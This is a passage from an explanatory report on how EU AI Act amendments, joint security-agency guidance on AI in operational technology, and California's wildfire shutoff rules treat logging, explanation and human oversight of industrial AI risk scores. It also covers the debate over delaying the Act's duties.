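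The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, so that a component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of areas such as performance, convenience or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also does not count if it needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to safety. A wireless vibration sensor, for example, might need assessment only because of its radio.

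The law firm Orrick calls the test narrower in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change is modest for the compressor, because the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way in its draft, and a score that could miss a dangerous fault still has to pass the test about failure.

The regulation made a bigger change for industry by moving machines to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The regulation lists the provisions these must reflect, including those on logs, instructions and oversight by design. The list omits Article 26, so the AI Act will not oblige a firm that runs a high-risk machine to assign someone with the competence and authority to oversee it, although the manufacturer will have to build the machine so that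 a person can. Workplace safety law may impose that duty, and Article 26 still applies if the score also counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

The regulation also weakened a general duty on training. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This duty covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, so it is one of the few parts of the Act that apply to a risk score used only for scheduling.

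### The security agencies' guidance

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia led the group, which included agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance deals with industrial control much more directly than the AI Act does, but it is not law.

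The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, which means preventing physical harm from the equipment. They say operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs, limit how much it actively controls equipment without a person involved, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when it performs badly. The agencies single out AI that acts on equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

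They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since they can produce plausible but false information. This would rule out using a language model to decide whether to stop the compressor, but not using one only to put stored contributions into words.

The agencies recommend interpretable models, or tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, where possible. But they call it an open question whether explanation techniques would be adequate for operational technology. The evidence in earlier sections supports their caution, because an explanation can attribute a score to the wrong input, and even a faithful one may do little to improve decisions.

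Their most useful suggestion for catching errors is to train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, which doesn't depend on explanations. For example, a technician with a handheld vibration meter can discover a loose sensor even if the factor list ranks vibration first.

The guidance includes an invented example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example defines success as cutting downtime by 25%, cutting maintenance costs by 15%, and making the equipment 10% more effective overall. The only risk it lists is that the firm might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure is surely worse, and none of the three targets measures whether staff catch the system's mistakes.

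The example also requires erroneous alarms to be rare but doesn't define "rare". As the base-rate example showed, a model that seldom flags healthy machines can still be wrong in most of its alerts. Elsewhere, the agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real problems, and a purchasing contract should require the same comparison.

### A record, an explanation or a person

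California's rules on turning off the power to prevent wildfires come from a sector regulator, and they ask for something different again.

| | Record | Explanation | Person able to intervene | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic log, kept for at least six months | Instructions for interpreting the output | Trained overseer who can override and stop the system | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
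| Joint security guidance | Inputs and outputs | Interpretable models or explanation tools where possible | A person involved in critical actions | Voluntary |
| California's shutoff rules | Public report after each shutoff | The harm on each side and how the company weighed it | A company officer decides | Law, with fines |

"Explanation" means three different things here. The AI Act requires instructions that describe how the system works in general. The security agencies discuss tools that explain a particular output, such as the compressor's 23%. California asks for the reasons for the decision itself, which include matters that no model supplies, such as how much weight to give to people who depend on medical equipment.

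Of the three approaches, California's does the most to show whether anyone exercised judgement. It let the regulator spot that Edison's ratios were missing and penalise the company. A firm could keep every log that Article 12 requires without recording why the planner accepted the score. But a public report comes after the event, too late to help the person deciding, and would be far too much work for a routine pump inspection, so it suits rare decisions that affect many people.

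None of the three explicitly requires a test of whether the person in charge would notice a wrong score. The AI Act comes closest because it requires effective oversight, and regulators could insist on evidence from such a test when they enforce it.

### The dispute over delay

Industry argues that the AI Act's duties should be postponed because firms could not tell how to comply. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows the official European standards, but those standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk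 AI guidelines* reports that they had been due in February. The European Union also cited slow progress in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the duties.

This argument is strong where the duty is technical. A compressor manufacturer that designs its own accuracy test in 2026 may have to redo the work when the standard arrives. Uncertainty about classification is also a burden, as the grid examples show.

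Opponents can reply that firms could meet many of the duties without a standard, such as keeping a log for six months or giving a trained person the authority to reject a score. The EU could have brought in those duties on time and postponed the rest. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses against treating the amendment as a general pause, because the rules on general-purpose models and most transparency duties still apply. However, nearly all the duties that matter for an industrial risk score have been postponed.

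The exemption for older systems strengthens the opponents' case. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Once a vendor has lawfully sold or installed one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model under the exemption. The delay therefore gave infrastructure operators 16 more months to install scoring systems in plants that can run for decades, and the Act may never fully regulate those systems.

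The exemption also gives firms a reason to keep an old model unchanged. Replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one would probably count as a significant change in design, which would trigger all the duties from which the old model was exempt. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on new data counts, so a firm that wanted to be sure of keeping the exemption could stop retraining, even as its machines and their readings changed.
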